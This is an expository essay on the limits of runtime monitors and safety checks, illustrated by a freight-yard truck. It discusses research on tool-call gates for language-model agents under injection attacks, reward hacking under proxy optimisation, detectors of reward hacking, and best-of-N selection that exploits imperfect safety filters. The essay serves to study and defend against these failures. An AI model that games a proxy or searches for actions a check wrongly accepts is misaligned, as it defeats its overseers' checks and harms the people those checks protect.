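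A well-known requirement of this type in computer security is the rule against information leaks, which forbids a program's visible output from depending on a secret. Checking it requires knowing what the output would have been with a different secret, and the actual run cannot show that. Schneider uses this rule as an example of a policy that no execution monitor can enforce exactly.

A monitor can sometimes detect a violation by combining several runs, even when no single run proves it. Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb's *If At First You Don't Succeed* gives the example of a rule that a server able to receive a query must not also be able to close the connection. A run that begins with a query doesn't prove a violation on its own, and neither does a run that begins with a closure. Together they do, because both began in the same state, so the server could do either from there. When the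 relevant choice comes later in the run, the monitor also needs to know that the earlier steps led to the same state both times.

The yard cannot run Tuesday again with the previous controller. It could keep that controller on half its trucks and assign trailers to the two groups at random, but this would only estimate the average difference per trailer, not establish what the previous controller would have done on Tuesday.

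### Averages and probabilities

Suppose the yard requires that at most 1 per cent of trailers arrive damaged. If the requirement covers the next thousand trailers, a monitor can check it by counting, and the eleventh damaged trailer is a violation. If it covers the long-run average over an endless run, no finite record can refute it, because enough good deliveries later can outweigh any bad start. If it means that each trailer has at most a 1 per cent chance of damage, a record can provide evidence for or against it but cannot prove or disprove it.

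Treating the system as random does not by itself make more requirements monitorable. *On Probabilistic Monitorability*, by Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, defines a probabilistic version of a correct monitor. On every random system of a standard type, the monitor's chance of accepting must not exceed the chance that the run satisfies the requirement, and its chance of rejecting must not exceed the chance of a violation. This definition is equivalent to the ordinary one. If a monitor wrongly accepts even one run, some random system produces that run with certainty, and the monitor fails the probabilistic test on that system. The probabilistic and ordinary definitions of a monitor that catches every violation are also equivalent.

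Further progress requires tolerating some error or assuming something about the system. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) does both. Its monitors watch one long run of decisions, such as a bank's loan decisions for two groups of applicants, and estimate quantities such as the difference in approval rates. After each decision, the monitor reports an interval for the estimate and a confidence level. In the paper's experiments, an update took less than a millisecond.

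Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of the first 1,000 trailers in the yard arrive damaged. A standard calculation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the damage rate of about 0.2 to 1.2 per cent. The limit of 1 per cent lies inside this interval, so the result is inconclusive. If 20 of 4,000 trailers are damaged, the observed rate is the same, but the interval shrinks to about 0.3 to 0.8 per cent. This is entirely below the limit, so the monitor can report compliance with 95 per cent confidence.

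That confidence level applies to a single calculation, made at a time chosen in advance. If a monitor recalculates after every trailer, the probability that at least one of its intervals misses the true value can be far above 5 per cent. Henzinger and colleagues therefore distinguish pointwise guarantees, which hold separately at each moment, from uniform guarantees, which cover all moments at once. Uniform intervals are wider, but they are necessary for an alarm that may sound at any time.

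Their method also assumes that the underlying probabilities stay fixed. If the monitor receives only part of the system's state, the method further assumes, among other things, that the system has settled into a steady pattern and that its starting point affects it for no longer than a known time. Gradual failure breaks the assumption of fixed probabilities. Suppose 8 of the 20 damaged trailers were among the last 500. The recent rate is then 1.6 per cent, above the limit, while the upper end of the interval for the whole record is still 0.8 per cent.

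### Software agents that use tools

The same theory applies to language-model agents that send emails, transfer money and edit files. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses gates that inspect each tool call before it takes effect. Many of these calls are irreversible, so a gate cannot simulate an action and decide later whether to perform it, as an edit automaton does. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but a gate must either allow the payment, which may never be confirmed, or block it and interfere with a run that would have complied.

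Ray proved that if at least one run complies with a safety property, such a gate can enforce the property if and only if the gate's own memory and tests can recognise the acceptable records. The memory in Ray's model consists of a finite set of internal states, some stored values and counters. Such a gate can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, or a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access.

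Rule-writing languages can also be too expressive to analyse. If rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a set of rules would ever block anything. Ray identifies a restricted language whose counters only go up, for which an algorithm can always decide this.

These results assume that the gate can determine whether each condition is true. A program can add up transfers exactly, but checking a rule against emailing personal information requires a judge, usually another language model, which makes mistakes. Engineers can calibrate the judge's threshold on known violations to keep the expected miss rate below a chosen target. Ray tested 23 judges this way on instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and attacks. At a target of 5 per cent, every judge's calibrated threshold blocked everything.

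The small sample explains much of this result. Ray had 35 violations and split them in half for calibration and testing. Even catching all of 18 violations supports an upper bound on the miss rate of only about 1 in 19, or 5.3 per cent. At a target miss rate of 10 per cent, one judge missed 1 per cent of violations but wrongly blocked 78 per cent of the harmless instructions.

Blocking also changes what the agent does next. Two agents that behave identically without a gate can respond differently to a block, with one stopping and the other trying a different violation. Ray therefore reran an agent with gates in place, for 949 episodes under each condition. A strict gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but blocked 78 per cent of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25 to 18 per cent. A more lenient gate blocked 12 per cent of calls and left 30 successful attacks. In a separate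 paired comparison of 389 tasks, the strict gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with the gate in place, so records from an agent without a gate could not have revealed them.

### Replacing a requirement with a stricter one

Engineers can argue that they rarely need to check the original requirement, because they can check a stricter one instead. Any run that satisfies the ten-minute rule also satisfies the clearing rule, so enforcing the ten-minute rule is enough. Security engineers use the same approach to prevent information leaks, for example by forbidding a program to send any message after it has read a file.

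But a stricter rule also forbids acceptable runs, such as one where the program sends a harmless message after reading a file. Schneider notes the extreme case, a rule that forbids every run and therefore implies any requirement. A gate that blocks every call and a truck that never leaves its bay both come close to this.

How many false alarms a deadline causes depends on how long acceptable delays last. Suppose that out of 1,000 blockages in the yard, 950 clear by themselves within ten minutes, 45 take up to an hour, and 5 never clear without help. A ten-minute deadline triggers 50 alarms. All 50 are correct under the ten-minute rule, but 45 are false alarms if routes only have to clear eventually. A one-hour deadline triggers only the 5 useful alarms, each 50 minutes later. The clearing rule doesn't determine which deadline is better, so the operator has to weigh wasted call-outs against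 lost time.

The damage rule is harder to replace. It requires that damage on any given day be no worse than it would have been under the previous controller. Since that controller might have damaged nothing, the only checkable substitute that guarantees this is "no damage at all", which no working freight yard could meet. A fixed allowance, such as last year's damage rate, is practical, but a worse controller could pass if the cargo happened to be unusually sturdy. A limit on cornering speed is even easier to check, but loads can also shift under hard braking, so a truck could obey the limit on every corner and still damage more cargo than before.

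## How optimising a proxy objective causes harm that no check reports

A monitor can miss harm because no limit covers it, as with the yard's cargo damage, or because the monitor makes a mistake, such as accepting a gap that is too short. Optimisation makes both cases more dangerous. A controller that maximises a proxy will give up anything unmeasured for a higher score, and one that tries many actions against an imperfect check will tend to find those the check wrongly accepts.

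### Harm inside the permitted region

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, distinguish three ways in which a proxy can be wrong. It can have the wrong weights, so that it includes everything that matters but undervalues part of it. If a yard charges its controller 5 euros for breaking a pallet worth 200, the controller will break pallets whenever the time saved is worth more than 5 euros. A proxy can also capture the wrong concept, as when a road planner who wants short commutes rewards high average speed. Or it can have the wrong scope. A city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets, and if a yard inspects loads at only four of its docks, trailers bound for the others may be handled more roughly.

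In 2022, Pan and colleagues tested nine such proxies in four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID-19 outbreak, the Atari game Riverraid and insulin dosing for a diabetic patient. In their main experiment, they trained controllers of increasing size, the largest with hundreds to thousands of times as many parameters as the smallest. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those, it fell suddenly, when the controllers reached a certain size and began to behave differently.

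One of the sudden shifts happened where cars join a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small controllers merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to make room, but the average commute became longer because some passengers never got onto the road. A constraint check on gaps and speeds would not have flagged this, because the stopped cars kept a safe distance and stayed under the speed limit.

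In the COVID-19 simulation, a larger controller imposed restrictions earlier than a smaller one. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it caused political damage because people had to accept strict rules before they could see many infections. The proxy did not measure that damage.

The other four proxies did not lower the true reward. In one version of Riverraid, for example, the proxy rewarded survival and penalised shooting, while the true objective was the game's score. Larger controllers flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints.

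A proxy can correlate with the true objective and still cause harm when optimised. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most of their tasks, including some in which optimising the proxy did harm. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain that designers choose a proxy with ordinary behaviour in mind, and it may track the true objective well for as long as behaviour stays ordinary. Among human-like drivers, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, but those drivers do not park on the ramp to keep the average speed high, as an optimised controller might. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a proxy by its correlation with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving, and say that reward hacking occurs only when optimising the proxy produces less true reward than the base policy did.

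The yard's operators could make the same mistake. Suppose their most skilled human drivers were both the fastest and the gentlest. In the yard's records, deliveries and intact cargo would rise together, so deliveries would seem a good measure of both speed and gentleness. But a learned controller can raise deliveries by cornering harder, which the skilled drivers never did.

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

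Even if nobody can measure the true objective, a monitor might detect that the controller has started to behave strangely. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark called Polynomaly to test this idea. A detector receives a trusted policy, which people have found acceptable, and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic. Their detectors run the unknown policy in simulation. At regular intervals, they compare the probabilities that the two policies assign to each action in the same situation, then combine the differences into a score.

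The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so it does not depend on the alarm threshold. Guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect ranking gives 100.

Pan and colleagues report three detectors that scored between 45 and 89 per cent across five tasks, and each fell below 60 per cent on at least one task. Their relative performance also changed from task to task. In the COVID-19 simulation, a detector that averaged the differences over the run scored 45 per cent, while one that used their range scored 88. An operator without examples of real failures could not have known which to install. The samples were also small. The COVID-19 task had six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, which makes 42 pairs, and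 the detector that scored 45 per cent ranked 19 of them correctly.

These detectors measure how far a policy's actions differ from the trusted policy's, so they can raise the alarm even when the new policy drives better. They can also miss harm because, as Laidlaw and colleagues point out, comparing actions leaves out the states those actions lead to. Entering every bend 5 per cent faster is a small change in action, but it may be enough to make a load slide.

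Published results for later detectors are better, but many of these detectors use information that a truck's monitor would not have. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combined six detectors and tested them on 2,156 training episodes that experts had labelled. The detectors caught 81.7 per cent of the hacking, and 78.4 per cent of their alarms were correct. But two of the six compare the proxy reward with the true reward, which researchers can do in a simulator where they have defined both. Nobody computes the true reward in the yard, and if somebody did, the controller could be trained on it directly.

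Language models can also detect hacks by reading a record of what another model did. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, tested six models on 5,021 task records, and the best reached an AUROC of 96 per cent. However, the four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on records of agents that used tools over many steps than on the other records, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. The tool-use records also differed in length, format and origin, so tool use may not be the cause.

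A language model can judge whether an action serves a task's purpose only if the record contains enough information about that purpose and about what happened. A coding agent's record usually includes the request and the code, but the truck's log of speeds, gaps and brake commands does not show whether a pallet broke.

### Retrying until the check makes a mistake

Even a check with the right limit sometimes accepts a dangerous action. Suppose the truck must park a trailer in one of ten bays, all of which are in fact too short. A sensor measures each bay separately, and the check wrongly accepts a short bay 5 per cent of the time. The controller tries the bays in turn and takes the first that passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that it takes a short bay is

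$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

Wan and colleagues give an example with this structure, in which the chance reaches 92 per cent after fifty candidates. How fast the risk grows depends on how the errors are related. If one miscalibrated sensor makes the same error at every bay, either all the bays pass or none do, and the risk stays at 5 per cent. In the worst case no two errors coincide, so the risk rises by 5 points with each bay, to 50 per cent after ten and 100 per cent after twenty. The 5 per cent figure is therefore accurate for a single bay but is a poor guide to the risk from a controller that can choose among many, which is why the guarantee Wan and colleagues proved depends on the whole set of admitted actions.

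### Contamination and amplification

A controller that ranks its options can do worse than one that takes the first option to pass the safety check. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a common way to run language models. The system draws $N$ candidate answers, discards those that a learned safety model judges unsafe, and picks the remaining answer that a learned reward model scores highest. Safety hacking occurs when the chosen answer passed the safety model but is unsafe.

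Wachi and colleagues divide the failure into two stages. Contamination is the share of unsafe answers among those that pass the check. Amplification is the further increase in risk when the reward model favors unsafe answers over safe ones. If the system picks at random among the answers that pass, the risk equals the contamination, however many candidates it draws. If it picks by score, the risk depends on whether safe or unsafe answers score highest.

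Let $\Psi_A(t)$ be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the check and scores above $t$, and let $\Psi_B(t)$ be the same probability for an unsafe answer. If some sequence of score levels $t_N$ satisfies

$$N\,\Psi_A(t_N) \to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad N\,\Psi_B(t_N) \to \infty,$$

then the probability of safety hacking tends to 1. The two products are the expected numbers of safe and unsafe answers above the level $t_N$. The condition therefore describes a case where, as the search grows, the very highest scores come almost entirely from unsafe answers.

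Suppose each draw has a 1 per cent chance of producing an answer that is unsafe, passes the check and outscores every safe answer the model could give. The system then returns an unsafe answer whenever at least one such draw occurs. The probability of an unsafe answer is therefore at least $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 0.63, with 100 draws, and at least about 0.99 with 500.

Wachi and colleagues prove that a large enough search can make safety hacking nearly certain even when both learned models have arbitrarily small average errors. Suppose that one in a million of the truck's candidate plans is unsafe, passes the check and outscores every safe plan. A planner that picks the best of 256 plans ten times a second evaluates about 3 million plans in twenty minutes. If the plans are independent, it has a 95 per cent chance of having chosen an unsafe one by then.

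In a simulation, 39 per cent of candidates were safe and passed the check, 1 per cent were unsafe and passed, and the check correctly rejected the other 60 per cent. The reward model's errors were five times as large for the unsafe candidates that passed as for the safe ones, so some unsafe candidates got very high scores. The system chose an unsafe answer in 2.3 per cent of the cases in which anything passed when it had one candidate, rising to 99.96 per cent when it had 8,192.

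The effect was much smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 responses to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, then filtered them with Llama Guard. When they ranked the remaining responses with the Beaver reward model, the rate of safety hacking rose from 9.1 per cent with one candidate to 13.4 per cent with 256. When they replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the same responses and filter, the rate fell to 6.8 per cent. All the responses that passed the filter were unsafe in only 1.6 per cent of cases, whichever reward model was used, so the difference came from cases where both safe and unsafe responses had passed. A separate classifier labelled the responses as safe or unsafe, so its mistakes also affect these figures.

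Training can also reinforce behaviour that a scorer wrongly rewards. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a learned model that scores camera images of each attempt. Before training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2 per cent of attempts and wrongly opened the upper drawer in 14.1 per cent. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. When the simulator scored the attempts instead, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate hardly changed. On a physical robot, training with Robometer raised the wrong-drawer rate from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent.

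Two common checks would have missed the problem. Task success rose, and Robometer looked accurate, with an AUROC of 85 per cent for telling successes from failures. But about five in six of the original failures were easily recognised attempts that achieved little. For telling successes from wrong-drawer failures, the AUROC was only 54 per cent.

Luo and colleagues explain the result by a rule that training makes an outcome more frequent if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer scored far higher than barely moving any drawer, so training turned some of the weak attempts into successes and others into wrong-drawer failures. Engineers can apply the rule before training, using attempts by the initial policy, but they have to know which failure to look for. The rule's predictions held in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues tried it. Once engineers know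 the failure, they may be able to repair it. Luo and colleagues re-rendered the images with every object not named in the instruction returned to its original place, so opening the wrong drawer no longer raised the score. The wrong-drawer rate then rose by only 1.9 points.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes another audit to run before training, for gates that allow or block a software agent's actions. The audit compares a deliberately degraded verifier with an exact one on a grid of test cases and calculates the size and sign of the resulting selection error. An exact verifier is available because the gate follows written rules over 124,416 possible situations. The yard has no exact verifier for cargo damage.

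### Limiting the optimisation

If strong optimisation amplifies errors, an obvious remedy is to optimise less. Wachi and colleagues prove a limit on the risk for any selection method that stays close to a random choice among the answers that pass. Let $\kappa$ be the contamination, and let $\chi^2$ measure how far the method departs from random choice. Then

$$\bigl|P(\text{unsafe answer}) - \kappa\bigr| \le \sqrt{\chi^2\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}.$$

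If 2.5 per cent of the answers that pass the filter are unsafe and $\chi^2 = 1$, the risk of choosing an unsafe answer is at most about 18 per cent, however many candidates the system draws. If $\chi^2 = 0$, the system chooses at random and the risk is exactly 2.5 per cent. Reducing it further requires a better filter, because choosing less aggressively does not remove the unsafe answers that have already passed.

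Weaker optimisation does not always reduce the risk either. In the language-model experiment with Skywork, a cautious selection method chose unsafe answers 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with 6.8 per cent for taking the highest-scoring answer. Skywork tended to rank safe answers above unsafe ones, so following its scores more closely helped. The theory also assumes that the system draws its candidates independently. Wachi and colleagues warn that a search that uses earlier scores to generate new candidates may amplify errors more, though they do not prove this.

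Engineers can apply the same remedy to harm inside the permitted region by keeping a controller close to familiar behaviour during training. Laidlaw and colleagues penalise a controller for visiting states and taking actions in different proportions from a reference policy. They prove that the proxy reward minus this penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The penalty must be larger when the proxy correlates more weakly with the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead trains the controller against the worst reward function that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Its guarantee covers only policies that stay within the states and actions that occur under the reference policy, because elsewhere the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward can be.

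Both methods need a value for the correlation. The yard would have to measure cargo damage under its human drivers to get a reliable one. Even then, a strong penalty would keep the truck driving much as those drivers did, which limits the benefit of a learned controller.

### Whether more constraints would close the gap

The yard could add a limit each time it discovers a new kind of harm, capping cornering speed, then braking force, then vibration, until nothing harmful remained inside the permitted region. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) provides a model that helps test this strategy. In the model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, each with a lowest possible value. Resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one attribute means lowering another. The proxy rewards only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$.

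Their first theorem states that if optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, lowering it a little would free resources to raise an attribute that the proxy rewards. The score could still improve, so optimisation would not have finished.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy rewards only revenue and quality. For illustration, suppose the system starts with 3 units each of revenue and quality and 6.4 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 18.8. Optimising the proxy can at first raise the total to as much as 20, when all four attributes are at 5. If optimisation continues and no attribute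 can fall below zero, revenue and quality end at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at zero, a total of 14.1.

In this model, a constraint raises the floor under an attribute. Requiring at least 4 units of diversity raises the final total from 14.1 to 17.0, but that is still below the starting total, and well-being still falls to zero. If the designers can also require 4 units of well-being, the final total is 19.7. Constraints therefore work when they cover every attribute that matters and the floors are high enough. But designers leave well-being out because it is extremely hard to measure, and a monitor cannot enforce a floor under something it does not measure. The attributes with floors also end up exactly at those floors. A truck with a cap on cornering force would take its bends at the cap, just as it kept the shortest gap its rule allowed.

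Researchers disagree about how much harm the omitted attributes can do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes total value below any given level. The theorem requires that some omitted attribute can fall far enough, and Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that natural limits may prevent this. In one of Neth's examples, optimising a single attribute drives the other to zero but still raises total value from 4 to about 4.25. Neth also points out that the theorem's conditions exclude any measure of value with a worst possible level, although optimising a proxy can clearly do harm in such cases too.

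Neth proposes a weaker condition. If some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's, then optimising the proxy to the end leaves people worse off than they started. The yard probably meets this condition, since no number of extra deliveries would compensate for destroying every load. The result covers only the final state, not how soon the losses begin.

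Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and their weights. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, notes that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint while it hacks its reward. Singha's method gives less weight to rewards about which learned models or human judges disagree, because it assumes that disagreement is a sign of a wrong reward. The method would not reduce the weight of the yard's delivery count, because everyone agrees on how many trailers arrived.

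Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. One is to have the controller leave every omitted attribute unchanged, which prevents the harm in their model but is difficult when nobody has a complete list of those attributes. The other is to let people revise the proxy as conditions change, so that it always rewards the attributes that currently matter most. They prove that this can produce steady improvement if the controller does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Neth replies that choosing the right attributes requires measuring all of them, and the difficulty of doing that is why a proxy was needed. Neth suggests the less demanding rule of stopping optimisation once things are getting worse overall, but even this requires someone in the yard to open the trailers and count the broken pallets.

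## What happens when the check uses an outdated model

A predictive check compares the limit with a forecast, so an outdated model can make an unsafe action look safe.

### How the truck uses up its margin

On day 100 the yard truck is driving at 10 m/s, 11 metres behind another vehicle (all its numbers are illustrative). Its worn brakes slow it at only 4 m/s², so it needs 12.5 metres to stop. Its filter still uses 5 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 10 metres, so it accepts the gap. The filter repeats this calculation ten times a second with the same result, so its log shows no violation.

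If the vehicle ahead stops instantly, the truck needs 1.5 metres more to stop than it has. The filter detects the problem during braking, because the truck slows less than the model predicts. After 5 metres, the truck is 6 metres from the obstacle and still moving at 7.7 m/s. The filter's formula now gives a stopping distance of 6 metres, which leaves no buffer. From then on the filter predicts a collision, but the truck is already braking as hard as it can.

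When brakes lose a fraction $\delta$ of their strength, a stopping distance of $D$ metres grows to $D/(1-\delta)$. A buffer of $m$ metres therefore covers a loss of at most

$$\delta = \frac{m}{D+m}.$$

The truck's 1-metre buffer covers a braking loss of 1/11, or about 9 per cent, which the brakes reach on day 46. The same buffer covers a loss of 29 per cent at 5 m/s but only 4 per cent at 15 m/s, so low-speed tests would make it look more protective than it is at high speed.

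### How much model error a barrier function tolerates

A barrier-function filter limits how fast the safety function $h$ may fall, but it can only calculate the rate that its model predicts. The true rate is that prediction plus a model error $e$:

$$\dot h_{\text{true}} = \dot h_{\text{model}} + e.$$

Engineers can allow for the error by adding a margin $c$ to the condition, so that the filter accepts an action only if

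$$\dot h_{\text{model}} \ge -\alpha(h) + c.$$

The true rate is then at least $-\alpha(h) + c + e$. The original condition still holds as long as $c \ge -e$, meaning that the margin is at least as large as the loss the model error causes. If the loss is larger than the margin, the filter may approve an action that breaks the original condition, and the guarantee no longer applies. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) gives the equivalent condition for discrete-time systems.

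The error $e$ depends on how hard the truck brakes. It is zero up to 4 m/s², which covers everyday driving, because the worn brakes still deliver the commanded deceleration. But the model is wrong in the emergency stop on which the guarantee depends. At full braking from 10 m/s, it predicts that $h$ will stay constant, but $h$ actually falls at 2 m/s.

A margin of 2 m/s would be large enough to cover this error, but at the edge of the safe set no action could satisfy the stricter condition, because even in the model full braking only holds $h$ constant. The engineers would have to change $h$ by putting 4 m/s² into its stopping-distance formula, so that the truck starts to brake earlier.

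A filter can also make a machine more sensitive to errors in the model. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) examines a filter that limits how fast an aircraft pitches. The filter kept every simulated trajectory within the limits. But while it was intervening, the combined system had almost no stability margin left, so a slightly longer delay or stronger response than the model assumed could have made the system unstable.

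### Why a planner and its check fail together

A check is most useful when it fails for different reasons than the planner. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the arithmetic for redundant components. If two components each fail at most once in $n$ cases, and their failures are independent, both fail at most once in $n^2$ cases. Suppose the truck's planner and its filter each misjudge one gap in a hundred. If their errors are independent, a dangerous gap gets past both once in 10,000 cases. But if both read the braking figure from the same file, the filter approves every gap that the planner misjudged, and the rate stays at one in a hundred.

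Writing the two programs separately does not solve this. Wang and colleagues warn that shared data and shared internal representations can create common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several components fail at once. Two neural networks trained on the same logs from new trucks would both be wrong about worn brakes, and comparing them would not raise an alarm because they would agree.

Optimisation makes the shared error more dangerous, even if the model is right on average. For example, ten lanes in the yard might each have a true stopping distance of 12 metres, with the model's predictions scattered around that figure with a standard deviation of half a metre. The planner chooses the lane with the shortest predicted stopping distance, because it can follow most closely there. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the prediction for the chosen lane is on average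 about 0.8 metres too short. A filter with the same model accepts the resulting gap, so the error uses up most of a 1-metre buffer even when no brakes have worn.

*Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu et al., 2022) describes a method that counters model exploitation by keeping the controller among states and actions that resemble its training data. The method also looks ahead, because a familiar action can lead to a state from which every further action is unfamiliar. This helps when the model is wrong because it lacked data, but it would not help the worn truck, whose speeds, gaps and commands on day 100 all resemble the training data even though the effect of hard braking has changed.

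### Checks that use only measurements

A check can avoid using the model by comparing a measurement directly with a limit. With new brakes, the truck in the example would stop 1 metre from the obstacle, so the yard could set an alarm for any gap below 0.9 metres. On day 100 this alarm would correctly sound during the emergency stop, however wrong the braking model was. But by then the truck would be moving at 4.4 m/s, about a quarter of a second from impact.

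A wider limit gives more time to act. If the truck always kept 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead, it could stop from 10 m/s until its brakes had lost half their strength. But whoever chose 20 metres had to assume how weak the brakes might become, so a measured limit that leaves time to act also contains a simple model. With a 20-metre gap, the yard would also lose deliveries every day.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong models

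*Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) compared errors in the constraint signal with errors in the model of motion. The planner had to steer a simulated point to a goal without touching a round obstacle or leaving a square workspace. It repeatedly sampled candidate plans, discarded those that appeared to break a constraint, and drew new candidates around the best that remained. With exact information, it reached the goal safely in all five runs.

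The researchers then corrupted the constraint signal, in one test by adding random noise to the measured distances and in another by using a neural network that had learned the constraints only from the area to the left of the obstacle. Both times the planner flagged danger where there was none and never reached the goal. When they instead kept the constraints exact and gave the model of motion an 80 per cent error in speed, the planner reached the goal but broke constraints in three of the five runs. Its planned paths went safely around the obstacle, but the actual path cut into it.

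The researchers conclude that errors in the constraint signal cause excessive caution and errors in the dynamics cause false confidence. The truck results fit that conclusion, but five runs with a few chosen errors are not enough to establish a general rule. The caution probably arises because a plan fails if any one of its steps appears unsafe, so noise causes many good plans to be rejected. A constraint signal that consistently overstated the distance to the obstacle would also be dangerous.

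*BALLAST* tested smaller errors in a simulated water-treatment plant. Its controller keeps changing the plant's network addresses to confuse attackers, and a badly timed change can delay a command to a pump or valve. Before each change, a neural network forecasts tank levels and acidity for the next ten seconds. A shield blocks the change if the forecast comes too close to an alarm limit. The required margin is a fifth of the distance from the limit to the middle of the safe range, plus an allowance for ordinary forecast error.

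To imitate wear, the researchers altered the pump and valve settings inside the forecasting model. They then counted how often the plant left its safe range in 50 half-hour runs:

| Change in the forecasting model | Violations in 50 runs | Tracking error | Attack probes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.048 | 94.2% |
| Pump 5% less efficient | 0 | 0.062 | 91.8% |
| Pump 10% less efficient | 1 | 0.089 | 87.5% |
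| Valve friction 15% higher | 3 | 0.134 | 82.1% |
| Combined degradation | 5 | 0.178 | 78.3% |

The violation counts are too small to show exactly where the shield stops working. Zero violations in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8 per cent per run. The steady rise in tracking error (the plant's deviation from its target) is better evidence that the control got worse. With combined degradation, the shielded system had as many violations as a rival defence that used no forecasts, although the rival's tracking error was still about five times as large.

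The outdated model also made the shield too cautious. The shield blocked more address changes, so the defence detected fewer of the attackers' probes. Errors in the dynamics thus produced both false approvals and false rejections, which complicates the division that Roldan Sanchez and colleagues found.

In the experiment, the model assumed worn equipment while the simulated plant stayed new, which is the reverse of the usual situation. For the truck, this kind of error would only lengthen the gap, so it would be harmless. A tank can be too full or too empty, so errors in either direction may matter, but the experiment does not show how the shield would perform in a plant that had really worn. It also does not show that forecasting was necessary. The researchers acknowledge that tanks respond over minutes, so simply checking whether the plant was near its target might have worked about as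 well, but they did not test this.

### Robust margins, adaptation and expiry dates

One remedy is to prepare for the worst model in a plausible set. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, train controllers this way to cope with wear and other changes. If $\mathcal P$ is the set of models, the controller solves

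$$\max_{\pi}\ \inf_{p\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E^{p,\pi}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sup_{p\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E^{p,\pi}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Bigr] \le \beta.$$

The training method maximises the expected reward $r_t$ under the least favourable model, while keeping the expected safety cost $c_t$ below $\beta$ under the most dangerous one. The factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight. In simulations, controllers trained this way coped better with altered pole masses and leg lengths than ordinary controllers did. The constraint limits only the expected total safety cost, so it still permits individual violations.

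If the yard prepares for any deceleration between 4 and 5 m/s², the truck will usually be more cautious than it needs to be. It must keep a gap of 13.5 metres from the first day, although new brakes need only 11 metres with the buffer. The protection also lasts only until day 130, when the stopping distance passes 13.5 metres and the filter again accepts gaps that are too short.

Online adaptation reduces this problem by updating the model during operation. *LBA-CBF* (2026) describes a filter that holds a bank of candidate models and ranks them by their recent prediction errors. The filter allows only actions that are safe under every model that fits nearly as well as the best one. A tolerance setting determines how many models it considers, from the best alone to the whole bank. The safety guarantee depends on the bank being adequate, so a truck whose candidate models assume maximum braking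 of 3.5 to 5 m/s² would lose this guarantee once its brakes could deliver only 3 m/s².

Adaptation also needs data that can distinguish between the candidate models. After one hard stop, the truck's filter could discard the candidates that assume strong brakes, but routine stops at 2 m/s² fit all the candidates equally well. With only routine stops, a cautious filter would still have to assume the weakest brakes and would gain nothing over a fixed robust margin.

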